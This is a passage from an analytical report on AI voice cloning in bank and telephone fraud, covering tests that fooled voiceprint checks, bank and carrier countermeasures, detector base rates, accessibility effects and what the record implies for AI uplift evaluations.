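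Cox had a good recording of the right voice, he knew that the account used a voiceprint, and nobody would report him if he failed. A criminal might lack these advantages but could still find many people's voices and birthdays online, so some customers would have been vulnerable.

Lloyds replied that its Voice ID was optional, was one of several layers of security, and was safer than traditional security questions. Voice ID could be safer even though Cox got in, because criminals can buy or guess the answers to security questions, and until 2023 few could copy a voice. HSBC UK (2021) announced that its system had kept almost £249 million from telephone fraudsters in a year and that attempted fraud had halved. The £249 million is at least 14 times what all British telephone-banking fraud cost in any year from 2020 to 2024, so it probably includes a lot of money that criminals would never have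 managed to take. Still, if HSBC believed the figure, it had a strong reason to keep the system.

Other journalists soon repeated the test. In March 2023 a Guardian Australia reporter got past the voiceprint check at Centrelink, the country's benefits service, with a clone made from four minutes of speech. The agency responsible for Centrelink claimed its system could detect whether a voice was live, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Cyber Daily reported that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office customers had used voiceprints. In April a Wall Street Journal reporter fooled her credit-card company's voice check.

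In 2017, a BBC reporter's twin brother passed HSBC's voice check by imitating the reporter's voice without cloning it, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2023). Very few criminals could repeat this, because it depended on being the customer's twin. A person can impersonate a grandson or a chief executive quite well because the listener is frightened or deferential, but fear and deference don't affect software. Human impersonators were therefore a poorer substitute for clones against voiceprint checks than in the other frauds covered here, so the last-bottleneck claim should have its best chance of holding for voiceprints.

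### Pressure to stop using voiceprints

That letter was one of six that Sherrod Brown, the committee's chairman, sent to bank chief executives in May 2023. Vice, which had published Cox's test, named the banks as JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank. Brown asked what a caller could do after passing the voice check, how often the bank reviewed it, and what the bank was doing about AI.

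The replies did not reassure Brown. In a later letter, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*, he and three other senators wrote that banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting such threats. They asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, to review the risks and use its existing powers. *To Do* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposed a narrower rule that would let banks keep using voiceprints only if they added another check.

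In July 2025, Sam Altman called it "crazy" for banks to let customers move large sums after saying a challenge phrase, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). "AI has fully defeated that," he said, and he made the same claim about most other ways people prove who they are, except passwords.

Altman's phrase "fully defeated" is too strong for the evidence. The published tests show that a clone can get through, sometimes after several failures, but they don't give a success rate for any bank. He seems to have been relying on what others told him, since he said that "apparently" some institutions still used voiceprints. He warned that a bad actor was going to release the technology, although ElevenLabs had already been selling voice cloning to the public for two and a half years.

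NIST (2025) reached a similar but more careful conclusion about voices in its revised guidelines, released ten days after Altman spoke. The guidelines state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", while allowing faces and fingerprints under certain conditions. They give no reason specific to voices, but two of their general reasons for limiting biometrics apply directly to cloning: the false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, and a person's biometric features are not secret.

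NIST's guidelines cover US government systems, so banks don't have to follow them. They also show how hard it is to find a good replacement for voiceprints. NIST restricts codes sent over the telephone network, and it doesn't count any code that a user types in by hand as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can ask for the code and pass it on. A bank that replaced voiceprints with texted codes would stop clones from fooling its software, but a scammer could still call customers and talk them into reading out the code.

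### Who stopped, and who carried on

Few banks seem to have dropped voiceprints in response. Lloyds was still offering them in November 2026, nearly four years after Cox fooled its system with a computer-generated voice. The bank's *Voice ID* still told customers that "someone else won't be able to use Voice ID on your behalf".

HSBC's site still offered voice recognition in July 2026, and AIB's did in August. Halifax, part of the same group as Lloyds, was still using it when a customer tried to enrol in November 2025. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a British decision from early 2026, concerned a customer of first direct, an HSBC brand, who had failed its voice check. The ombudsman found the bank's reliance on Voice ID reasonable, partly because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". By then, a voice was easier to imitate than a password or PIN if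 enough of the person's speech was online.

In the United States, Chase offered voiceprints to most customers as of June 2026 and promised to extend them to more products, according to its site. It is less clear what the other five banks on Brown's list have done. In Australia, ANZ still offered Voice ID in its app in July 2026 as an extra check on certain transactions. National Australia Bank (NAB) launched a similar service in November 2019 and had enrolled about 120,000 customers by the following year, according to iTnews' *NAB targets 250,000 sign-ups to VoiceID* (2020). NAB (2025) announced facial checks in August 2025 as part of its strategy against scams, but that doesn't establish whether it had stopped verifying customers by voice.

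The Australian government kept its systems too. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) describes how the tax office makes and checks voiceprints. Australian Government Architecture, an official catalogue of public technology, still listed the Centrelink system in February 2026.

The clearest withdrawals came from two technology companies that supplied voice recognition to others. AWS stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID on 20 May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026. In its notice, AWS said only that it had decided this "after careful consideration". Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed a lack of investment and expertise. Amazon recommended Pindrop, another voice-authentication company, and helped customers transfer their stored voiceprints there, so it was not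 rejecting the method itself. The same article reports that Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, with nearly 200,000 members, was about to adopt voice authentication.

Microsoft also planned to retire its Speaker Recognition service on 30 September 2025, according to a volunteer moderator who answered a question from Karyna (2025), a developer, on the company's support site. Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* confirms that the company had paused new registrations but gives no reason. ValidSoft, a competitor, reported that Microsoft was also ending Nuance Gatekeeper, a voice-biometrics product. If so, some banks may have to change supplier regardless of their views on cloning.

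Most banks seem to have added checks instead of removing one. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining a voice with a PIN or security question, and looking for warning signs such as an unfamiliar device. In its 2025 survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies, a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes. Another 47% said they were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered all kinds of deepfakes, so it doesn't show how many attacks involved voiceprints.

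### Where are the thefts?

Among those who warned about voiceprints, Brown cited journalists' tests and the BBC twin, American Banker cited two of the same tests, and Altman gave no example. None of them identified a customer who had lost money because a criminal used a cloned voice to pass a bank's voice check. Such thefts may well have happened, but if they had been common and large, these critics would have had good reason to mention one.

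Banks could have hidden cases of voice-cloning fraud. A bank normally records its calls, so it can find out whether a voice was cloned much more easily than a frightened family can. But it has little reason to tell the public that its security failed, and it might record the loss as telephone-banking fraud.

The British totals limit how much voice-clone fraud could have been hidden in telephone-banking fraud. Even if criminals had used clones in all of it in 2025, they would have taken about two-fifths of what Arup lost. The banks' behaviour also suggests that the losses were small. Banks generally have to refund this kind of theft, so they would have had a strong reason to drop the voice check if a flaw in it had caused large losses.

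According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025. The journal also reports that banks' systems flagged about one in 750 calls as potentially fraudulent. These figures could all be right even if few thefts occurred, since a flagged call doesn't necessarily lead to a theft.

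A cloned voice is also only part of what a thief needs. The thief has to find a customer enrolled in the bank's voice check, get a recording of them, know their birthday or account details, and then move money to a new account without triggering another fraud check. Persuading the customer to make the payment avoids most of this. The lack of known thefts therefore suggests that voiceprints were rarely the only obstacle, more than it suggests that banks reacted quickly to cloning, since most banks kept the vulnerable voice check and relied on their other checks.

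### Payment controls that ignore the voice

Once a customer believes a fraudulent caller, the bank's best chance of preventing a loss is to check the payment. Britain is a useful example because its banks have introduced several such checks and publish figures for impersonation fraud.

A payee-name check compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they don't match. Britain's largest banks introduced these checks in 2020. They work best against redirected invoices, where the customer expects to pay a supplier with a particular name. They should be less effective against a fake acquisition, because the fraudster posing as a lawyer can supply the real name on the account and invent a reason for it. British losses to chief-executive fraud more than doubled in 2021, so the checks evidently didn't stop it. Invoice fraud fell after 2023,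 but that was too long after the checks were introduced to attribute much of the fall to them.

Delaying a payment makes both frauds harder because they depend on urgency. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An employee who agreed to keep a deal secret for an afternoon may find it hard to stay silent for three days, and a family will usually hear from the supposedly arrested grandson well before then. But the bank has to suspect the payment first, and it cannot hold every large transfer without also delaying house purchases and wages.

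Banks also look for signs that someone is coaching the customer. ANZ has introduced Active Call Status to counter romance scams and Screen Share Protect to counter people posing as bank staff. Their names suggest that they check what the customer's phone is doing during a payment, so they should work equally well whether the caller is a voice clone, an actor or a stranger. Australian scam losses fell in 2024, but banks, telephone companies and the government were all taking action at the time, so the fall doesn't show how much such features contributed.

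Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a direct reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not a company the size of Arup.

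In 2025, the first full year under the reimbursement rule, losses to chief-executive fraud fell by 53%. But investment-scam losses rose by 40%, although the rule covers many of those payments too. Losses to fraudsters posing as police or bank staff had been falling since 2021, well before the rule began. Reimbursement may have sped up the decline in impersonation fraud, but it can't be the main reason the decline started.

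One objection to reimbursement is that customers will be less careful if they expect a refund. That could be true of someone considering a suspiciously good investment, but it is much less plausible for a mother who believes a kidnapper has her daughter.

American victims have less protection. Brown and his colleagues complained that scam victims often had no way to get their money back from banks or payment apps. CBS News' *Americans lose millions of dollars each year to wire transfer fraud scams* reports that the Senate Banking Committee told four of the largest US banks that they should repay customers whom criminals had tricked into making wire transfers.

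A bank may still be able to recover money after it has been sent. The FBI reported that in 2024 its recovery team tried to stop about $848 million in some 3,000 cases, and that banks froze 66% of it. These cases are not typical, since the team can only act when someone reports the fraud quickly. Criminals kept about 34% of the money in these cases, so voice cloning would have to almost triple the amount they stole to make up for the freezes.

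All of these controls apply to bank transfers, but many family-emergency frauds end with cash. If a courier collects $15,000 from a customer's doorstep, the bank's only chance to intervene is when the customer withdraws the money. Sometimes that is enough, as it was for Ruth Card. Sharon Brightwell's caller told her to keep the purpose of the money secret, evidently because he saw the bank's questions as a threat.

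### People who depend on the telephone

Stricter checks also keep out genuine customers, and voiceprints did so from the start. MoneySavingExpert (2016), a British consumer site, reported that the bank first direct told one customer to visit a branch after a problem with its voice check. She got it fixed only by writing to the chief executive, and the bank gave her £100 as an apology. Another customer failed the check while abroad without internet access, and a simple payment took her well over an hour.

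Some people cannot use voiceprints. Lloyds advises against them for anyone who speaks through a synthesiser, because some synthesisers have the same voice. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6253088*, Halifax refused to enrol a customer who had also asked it to record his disability. The bank did not tell him why he was ineligible, and the ombudsman found that it did not have to.

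Security questions can be just as hard to get past. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6087454* concerns an HSBC customer who rang for a cheque book, failed a security question and said the bank then barred him from using his account. His nearest branch was about 250 miles away. In New Zealand, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older woman who rang about her statements, could not answer the bank's questions and lost access to online banking. She said the call made her feel like a scammer.

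The problem is worst for people who cannot easily switch to an app or a website. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind people and people with low vision prove their identity to US government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, although their table of results covers only 13 interviews. Ten of those 13 interviewees were worried about AI and other new threats. Several relied on the telephone as their main accessible way to reach the Social Security Administration, and one pointed out that voice could be both the easiest check for blind people and the one most exposed to cloning.

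The usual replacements for a voice check are often designed for people who can see. One participant could not get into her benefits account because the website kept rejecting her photographs of her identity card. Others had to start again whenever they left the page to fetch a code from their email. At a government office, a woman who could not read the screen had to say her Social Security number aloud in front of other people. Oommen and Sharma argue that inaccessible checks are also insecure, because people who cannot complete them alone have to share their secrets with someone else.

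In early 2025, the Social Security Administration decided to stop verifying people's identities by phone for many services and require them to go online or visit an office. It partly reversed the decision after disability advocates and lawmakers objected. A bank can offer more alternatives than a benefits agency, but one that dropped telephone checks without an accessible replacement would cause much the same trouble.

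The participants' experience suggests that good design matters more than which part of the body a system measures. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user with sounds and vibrations, but needed a sighted person's help with another face-recognition service that gave only visual instructions. Several preferred fingerprints. Another had verified his identity on a video call with a trained agent who told him where to hold his documents. That worked well for him, but as live video fakes improve, the agent will need to check something besides the caller's face and voice.

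## How telephone companies changed the way they verify calls and customers

Telephone companies can check which number a call comes from, but not who is speaking, so even a perfect check would leave the listener to judge the voice. If a thief calls from a woman's stolen phone, the network will correctly show her number. If she borrows a phone at a police station to call her family, it will correctly show a number they have never seen.

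The number still matters to a fraudster, because people use it to decide whether to answer. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a statement from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports a February 2026 survey of phone users. In the survey, 24% said they were likely to answer an unrecognised UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unrecognised foreign one. People would presumably be far more likely to answer a number they had saved under a daughter's name.

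### How carriers sign calls

Caller-ID spoofing is possible because the number on the screen is data that travels with the call, and modern telephone systems let callers change it. Some have good reasons to do so, such as a call centre that displays the main number of the bank it works for. Networks therefore can't simply block every call that displays a different number from the line it came from.

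The main American defence is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for digitally signing calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecommunications regulator, explains how it works. The caller's carrier creates a token containing the displayed number, the carrier's name and a one-letter rating of how much the carrier knows about the caller. It signs the token with a private key and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier checks the signature with a matching public key and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspected spam.

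| Level | What the signing carrier knows | Robocalls among calls at this level, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Who its customer is, and that the customer may use the number | 1.6% |
| B | Who its customer is, but not whether the customer may use the number | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, often because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

The last column comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of carriers that buy the company's software. Robocalls, which are automated calls usually made in bulk, were 3.2% of all calls in the data. A call signed at level A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, so the signature is of some use. But it is not evidence that the caller is honest, because a fraudster who opens an account and rents a number can properly receive an A.

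### Where signing breaks down

Almost half of American calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded, and that 33.8% had an A-level attestation. The signed share had been 38.0% in September 2025, which TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) described as the lowest level in 18 months.

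Old equipment is a major reason calls lose their signatures. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls using internet technology, so a call that crosses an older network loses its signature. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes an FCC proposal to make carriers upgrade their remaining older networks or adopt another form of authentication within two years. TransNexus suspected in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that some carriers were deliberately sending calls over older networks to hide that they had signed them.

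Calls from abroad are another weak point. The American carrier that first receives one usually has no relationship with the caller, so it can only give the call a C. That rating can help investigators find where the call entered the country, but it doesn't establish whether the displayed number is genuine.

Carriers also give A's to calls that shouldn't get them. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. A carrier that gives a B isn't vouching for the number, so only the A's were false assurances. The FCC also cites another industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A. Smaller carriers appear to be worse. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* lists weaknesses in their call signing among the reasons an A has become harder to trust. In data the company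 TNS gave the FCC for the first half of 2025, carriers outside the top tier had given an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with about 8% for some top-tier carriers.

The FCC blames part of this on what it calls a knowledge gap. The company that carries a call may not be the one that assigned the number, or the caller may have bought the service through several resellers. But some carriers also have little reason to ask questions, because they earn more when they carry more calls. One company's analysis attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers, so the problem may be concentrated enough for regulators to deal with.

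Regulators have started to cut off some carriers that don't help trace illegal calls. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC barred eight companies from US networks because they had ignored tracing requests, which carriers must answer within 24 hours.

Better signatures would not stop fraudsters from using numbers they had obtained legally. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) tightened its rules for internet-calling companies with direct access to US phone numbers, after robocallers used such companies to get around call authentication. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes further certification requirements for these companies. Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the regulator also barred China Mobile,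 China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access in November 2026. These rules may make numbers harder to get in bulk, but a gang making a few calls a day needs very few numbers.

### Which measures answered voice cloning

Most of these measures addressed older problems, and several came before cheap cloning.

| Measure | Date | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| US call signing | Framework in 2018, law in 2019, deadline in June 2021 | Robocalls and spoofing |
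| Extension to carriers that receive foreign calls, then other intermediaries | Rules in 2022 and 2023 | Unsigned calls |
| US rules against number hijacking | Adopted November 2023 | Criminals taking over phone numbers |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | Voice cloning and other AI-generated speech |
| UK blocking of foreign calls showing UK landline numbers | January 2025 | Spoofing |
| Tighter US rules on access to numbers | December 2025 and November 2026 | Robocalls and national security |
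| UK withholding of unverified mobile numbers | Takes effect July 2027 | Spoofing |

The American framework for signing calls dates to 2018, according to STI-GA (2026), the body that governs it. Congress required it in 2019 in a law against robocalls, according to Trusty (2026) in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. The deadline for carriers with internet-based networks was 30 June 2021, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a year and a half before ElevenLabs opened its tools to the public.

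Since September 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission*, carriers that hire another company to sign their calls have had to choose the attestation level themselves and have the calls signed with their own certificate. This means they can't blame the contractor for a false A-level attestation.

Stricter checks on customers are still only proposals. In 2026 the FCC proposed to specify how carriers should check the companies that send them calls, and what they must know before giving a call an A-level attestation. It also proposed to ban carriers from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. That ban could do more than signatures alone, because carriers can still deliver unsigned calls.

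### The fake Biden calls and the FCC ruling

The FCC's February 2024 ruling responded directly to AI-generated voices. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links it to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, though the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before those calls.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US robocall law. The ruling subjects AI voices to the same restrictions as recorded messages, so a telemarketer can still use one with the recipient's prior written consent. The FCC (2024) exaggerated when it announced that the ruling made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as *FCC Extends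 Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out.

The restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the artificial voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). They could cover some real-time voice conversion, although the wording seems written for agents who choose which clips to play.

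The ruling probably helps mainly with enforcement, since a criminal who pretends to be someone's kidnapped daughter is already breaking more serious laws. A state attorney general can pursue a caller for using an artificial voice without consent, and may not have to prove that anyone lost money. But someone still has to identify the caller and show that the voice was artificial, which investigators have rarely done publicly in the cases covered here.

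The New Hampshire calls also exposed a failure in call signing. The FCC found that a carrier called Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of them an A, the highest level of confidence, although they displayed a false number. Signing is supposed to establish whether the caller is entitled to use the number, but Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance and nobody had checked.

Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC also fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a law against deceptive caller ID. His fine was for the false number, not the cloned voice. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges that included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

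### Blocking and hiding foreign calls

Britain deals with spoofing from abroad more directly, by blocking calls that arrive from another country but display a British landline number. These calls are usually suspicious, so the network can block them without knowing anything about the caller. Ofcom's *New blocking requirements to protect consumers from scam calls from abroad* (2025) announced that carriers had to do this from 29 January 2025, with a few exceptions for legitimate calls. Carriers also block calls that display numbers on Ofcom's "Do Not Originate" list, which covers numbers that banks and other organisations use only to receive calls.

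Calls from abroad that show a British mobile number are harder to block, because some come from British customers who are travelling. Networks have no agreed way to check all such calls, so Ofcom exempted them from blocking, which left fraudsters abroad free to imitate a relative's mobile number. From 15 July 2027, Ofcom will expect carriers to connect these calls but withhold the number unless they can verify it. Ofcom dropped a further proposal to route all roaming customers' calls through their home networks, because it would have cost too much for little extra protection.

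Withholding the number may be more effective against family-emergency fraud than the survey suggests. Withholding an unrecognised number would reduce the share of people likely to answer only from 24% to 17%. But when a fraudster imitates a daughter's number, withholding it also stops her name from appearing on her mother's screen before she hears the cloned voice. However, some real daughters calling from abroad will also appear as withheld numbers, and their parents may not answer.

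Germany began hiding German numbers on most calls from abroad in December 2022, and Finland extended its protections to mobile numbers in October 2023. In the United States, the FCC proposed new ways to identify foreign calls in October 2025. *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a strategy to "label or quarantine" foreign traffic.

Blocking clearly stops many calls. The Independent's *Millions of calls from abroad to be blocked under new crackdown* reports that BT stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after voluntarily introducing the measures. By July 2026, Ofcom estimated that the major British carriers were blocking about 1% of all calls entering their networks. Yet 37% of phone users said in February 2026 that they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months.

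The effect on fraud is much harder to measure. British losses to impersonation fraud were already falling before the landline rule, so the rule can't have started the decline, though it may have helped to continue it.

American call signing has not visibly reduced the number of robocalls. Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts the total at 50 billion to 55 billion a year for the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025. Those totals include payment reminders and other legitimate calls, and signing might have prevented an increase. They are also a poor guide to family-emergency fraud, since the Montreal call centres used live callers. A drop of a few thousand calls from such a group would not be noticeable in a total that large.

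### Software that listens to the call

A phone or network can analyse the call itself instead of checking the number. One kind of software looks for traces of synthetic speech in the sound. Another looks for signs of a scam in the conversation, such as a demand for gift cards or an order to tell nobody. The second kind could work whether the voice is cloned or human, and whether the caller claims to be a grandson or his lawyer.

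Google introduced scam-conversation detection on its Pixel phones in late 2024. In 2025, the South Korean carriers LG Uplus and KT added synthetic-voice detection to their calling apps, alongside warnings based on what the caller says. Detecting synthetic voices is more clearly a response to voice cloning than anything carriers have done to verify numbers.

KT has reported accuracy above 90%, but accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector of something rare. If one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, software that never raises an alert is correct 99.99% of the time. To know whether an alert is worth believing, a user needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately:

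share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *d*) ÷ [(*p* × *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of calls that use a clone, *d* is the share of clones that the software catches, and *f* is the share of other calls that it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 calls in a million use a clone, and the software catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of other calls. It would catch 95 clones but also flag 9,999 other calls, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

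Someone who takes five calls a day would get a false alarm about every three weeks but a cloned call only about once every five and a half years. By then, most people would have learned to ignore the warning or turned it off. For half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one call in 10,500.

Human listeners would do even worse, because those tested by Barrington and colleagues judged about a third of real voices to be artificial. At the same rate of one clone in 10,000 calls, only about one in 5,400 of the voices they suspected would be a clone. People on real calls suspect fewer real voices, partly because they aren't listening for clones, so they would also miss more of them.

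The best way to make alerts more reliable is to look for clones only where they are more likely. If the software first picks out calls in which someone urgently asks for money, and one in 20 of those calls uses a clone, about 83% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The detector would miss any fraud that the first filter let through, but its alerts would be rare enough for people to take seriously.

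These calculations assume that the detector works as well on real calls as in testing. An ordinary phone line removes some of the detail that software might use to recognise a clone, and cloning tools keep improving, so the detection rate could fall while the false-alarm rate stays the same. Even when the detector correctly identifies an artificial voice, the call may not be fraudulent, because businesses use such voices for ordinary calls and some disabled people speak through a synthesiser.

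When Google expanded its service in March 2025, it said the software would not monitor calls from the user's contacts. This protects privacy and avoids many false alarms, but a fraudster who fakes the daughter's number could look like a contact. Better checks on numbers would make it safer to exempt contacts.

### Protecting customers' own numbers

Carriers also have to verify their own customers, since a criminal who takes over someone's number can defeat several protections. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades a carrier to move the number to a SIM card they control. In port-out fraud, the criminal moves the number to another carrier. Calls from the number can then correctly receive an A attestation. A relative who calls back to check may reach the criminal, who also receives any security codes that a bank sends by text.

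Mobile ID World's *Ofcom Expands Anti-Spoofing Rules to Block International Scam Calls* reports that SIM-swap fraud in Britain rose by 1,055%, but gives no period or starting number, so the rise could amount to few cases. The figure also doesn't show that cloned voices played any part. A carrier's employee has usually never spoken to the customer, so a caller with the right personal details and a plausible voice may be convincing enough without cloning the customer's voice.

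A cloned voice is more useful to a criminal if the carrier relies on voiceprints to verify customers, as some companies, including Spectrum in the United States, have done. Banks that use voiceprints have the same weakness, but the consequences can spread further at a carrier because control of a phone number may help the criminal get into accounts at other companies.

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile carriers to verify customers securely before moving their numbers, and to notify them of any request to do so. It had proposed the rules in 2021, before cheap voice cloning, because criminals were already hijacking numbers by other means. A notification is useful no matter how the criminal fooled the carrier, as long as the customer sees it in time.

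Hijacking a number would probably be too much work for most family-emergency frauds. The criminal would have to identify the right relative, pass the carrier's checks and make the call before the relative noticed that their phone had stopped working. Someone who could do all that might make more money by stealing from the relative's bank account.

### What would have stopped the known cases

Better number checks would have done little against the best-known executive frauds. The criminals who targeted Arup and WPP used messaging apps and online meetings, which lie outside the telephone-number system. Ferrari's executive already knew the call came from an unfamiliar number. In the 2019 British case, an Austrian number helped make the chief executive suspicious, but only after he had made the first payment.

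A number check might have mattered more in the $35 million case, where the call appeared to come from the company's headquarters. But the branch manager also had emails and a letter of authorisation, so a withheld number might have seemed like a minor oddity.

In one of the family cases, Jennifer DeStefano answered a call from a number she didn't recognise, so blocking spoofed numbers would not have protected her. Blocking them could have helped Sharon Brightwell if her call appeared to come from her daughter's phone, but reports disagree on whether it did.

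Stricter treatment of foreign calls would probably be the most effective measure against the Montreal call centres. They made many calls to the United States, and a label marking a call as foreign would have contradicted a caller posing as a grandson in a local jail. Without a label, a Canadian number doesn't look obviously foreign to an American, because the two countries share the +1 country code. But if the group had obtained genuine American numbers through a careless carrier, the network might have given its calls an A.

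Software that recognised the scam's script could have helped more than software that recognised a cloned voice, because the Montreal callers kept to one script whether or not they ever used a clone. Deborah Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone for five and a half hours, which would have given a detector plenty of time to warn her. She might still have dismissed the warning, as DeStefano did with a similar one during her own call.

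## What this implies for tests of capability uplift

Fraud statistics often appear a year or more after the tools that might have affected them. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs to judge the risk of misuse sooner, and usually relies on an uplift evaluation, which tests how much the system adds to what a wrongdoer could already do. Voice cloning is a rare chance to compare what such an evaluation would have predicted with what happened.

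### How an uplift evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat scenario, which describes the wrongdoer, the goal and the steps needed to reach it. They then choose some of the steps they can test safely. In some tests the AI works alone, for example on virology questions or a practice computer network. In others, people attempt a task with or without AI, and the evaluators compare their results.

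*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in safety research as an increase in human capability resulting from access to AI, with particular attention to whether the increase creates or amplifies risk. By that definition, only comparing people with and without AI access measures uplift directly. An AI system can score highly when tested alone and still add little for someone who already has a good textbook or doesn't know what to ask.

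The simplest measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

The ratio can mislead if it is reported without the underlying rates. Going from 2% to 4% and going from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of two, but the first adds two successes per hundred attempts and the second adds forty.

If the result of an uplift test crosses a threshold set in advance, the developer must add safeguards or hold the system back. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds based on what the AI can do, the estimated likelihood or severity of harm, the computing power used in training, and defined threat scenarios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely mainly on the first kind. These thresholds are the easiest to link to a test, but the developer still needs an argument that the ability would lead to harm, and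 that argument is often about a bottleneck.

### Where developers rely on bottlenecks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks in cyber operations. For example, it could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI says it worries that this may upset the balance between attackers and defenders by greatly increasing the number of attacks.

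OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, repeats the wording but specifies uplift to small organisations. This addition is useful because a large criminal group may have got past the same bottleneck years ago by hiring someone. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* likewise describes threat modelling as a way to find the critical bottlenecks for different kinds of attacker.

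Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from 8 July) comes closer to claiming that one last missing capability is holding back misuse. One of its thresholds is a system that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the primary barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. In this scenario, a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists without such a system. For weapons that already exist, the threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

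Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* used a stricter test, reserving its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. It defined its lower levels by the amount of uplift. Voice cloning would have failed the "uniquely enable" test because human impersonators could already commit both frauds. In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It identifies catastrophic outcomes in chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity and loss of control, along with the scenarios that could lead to them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts by identifying dangerous capability levels.

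Telephone fraud falls well below all of these thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The alleged $129 million executive-impersonation scheme would have had to be nearly eight times as large, and count as one incident, to reach even the lower threshold. The fraud record can therefore test the reasoning about bottlenecks, but not whether the companies set their thresholds at the right level.

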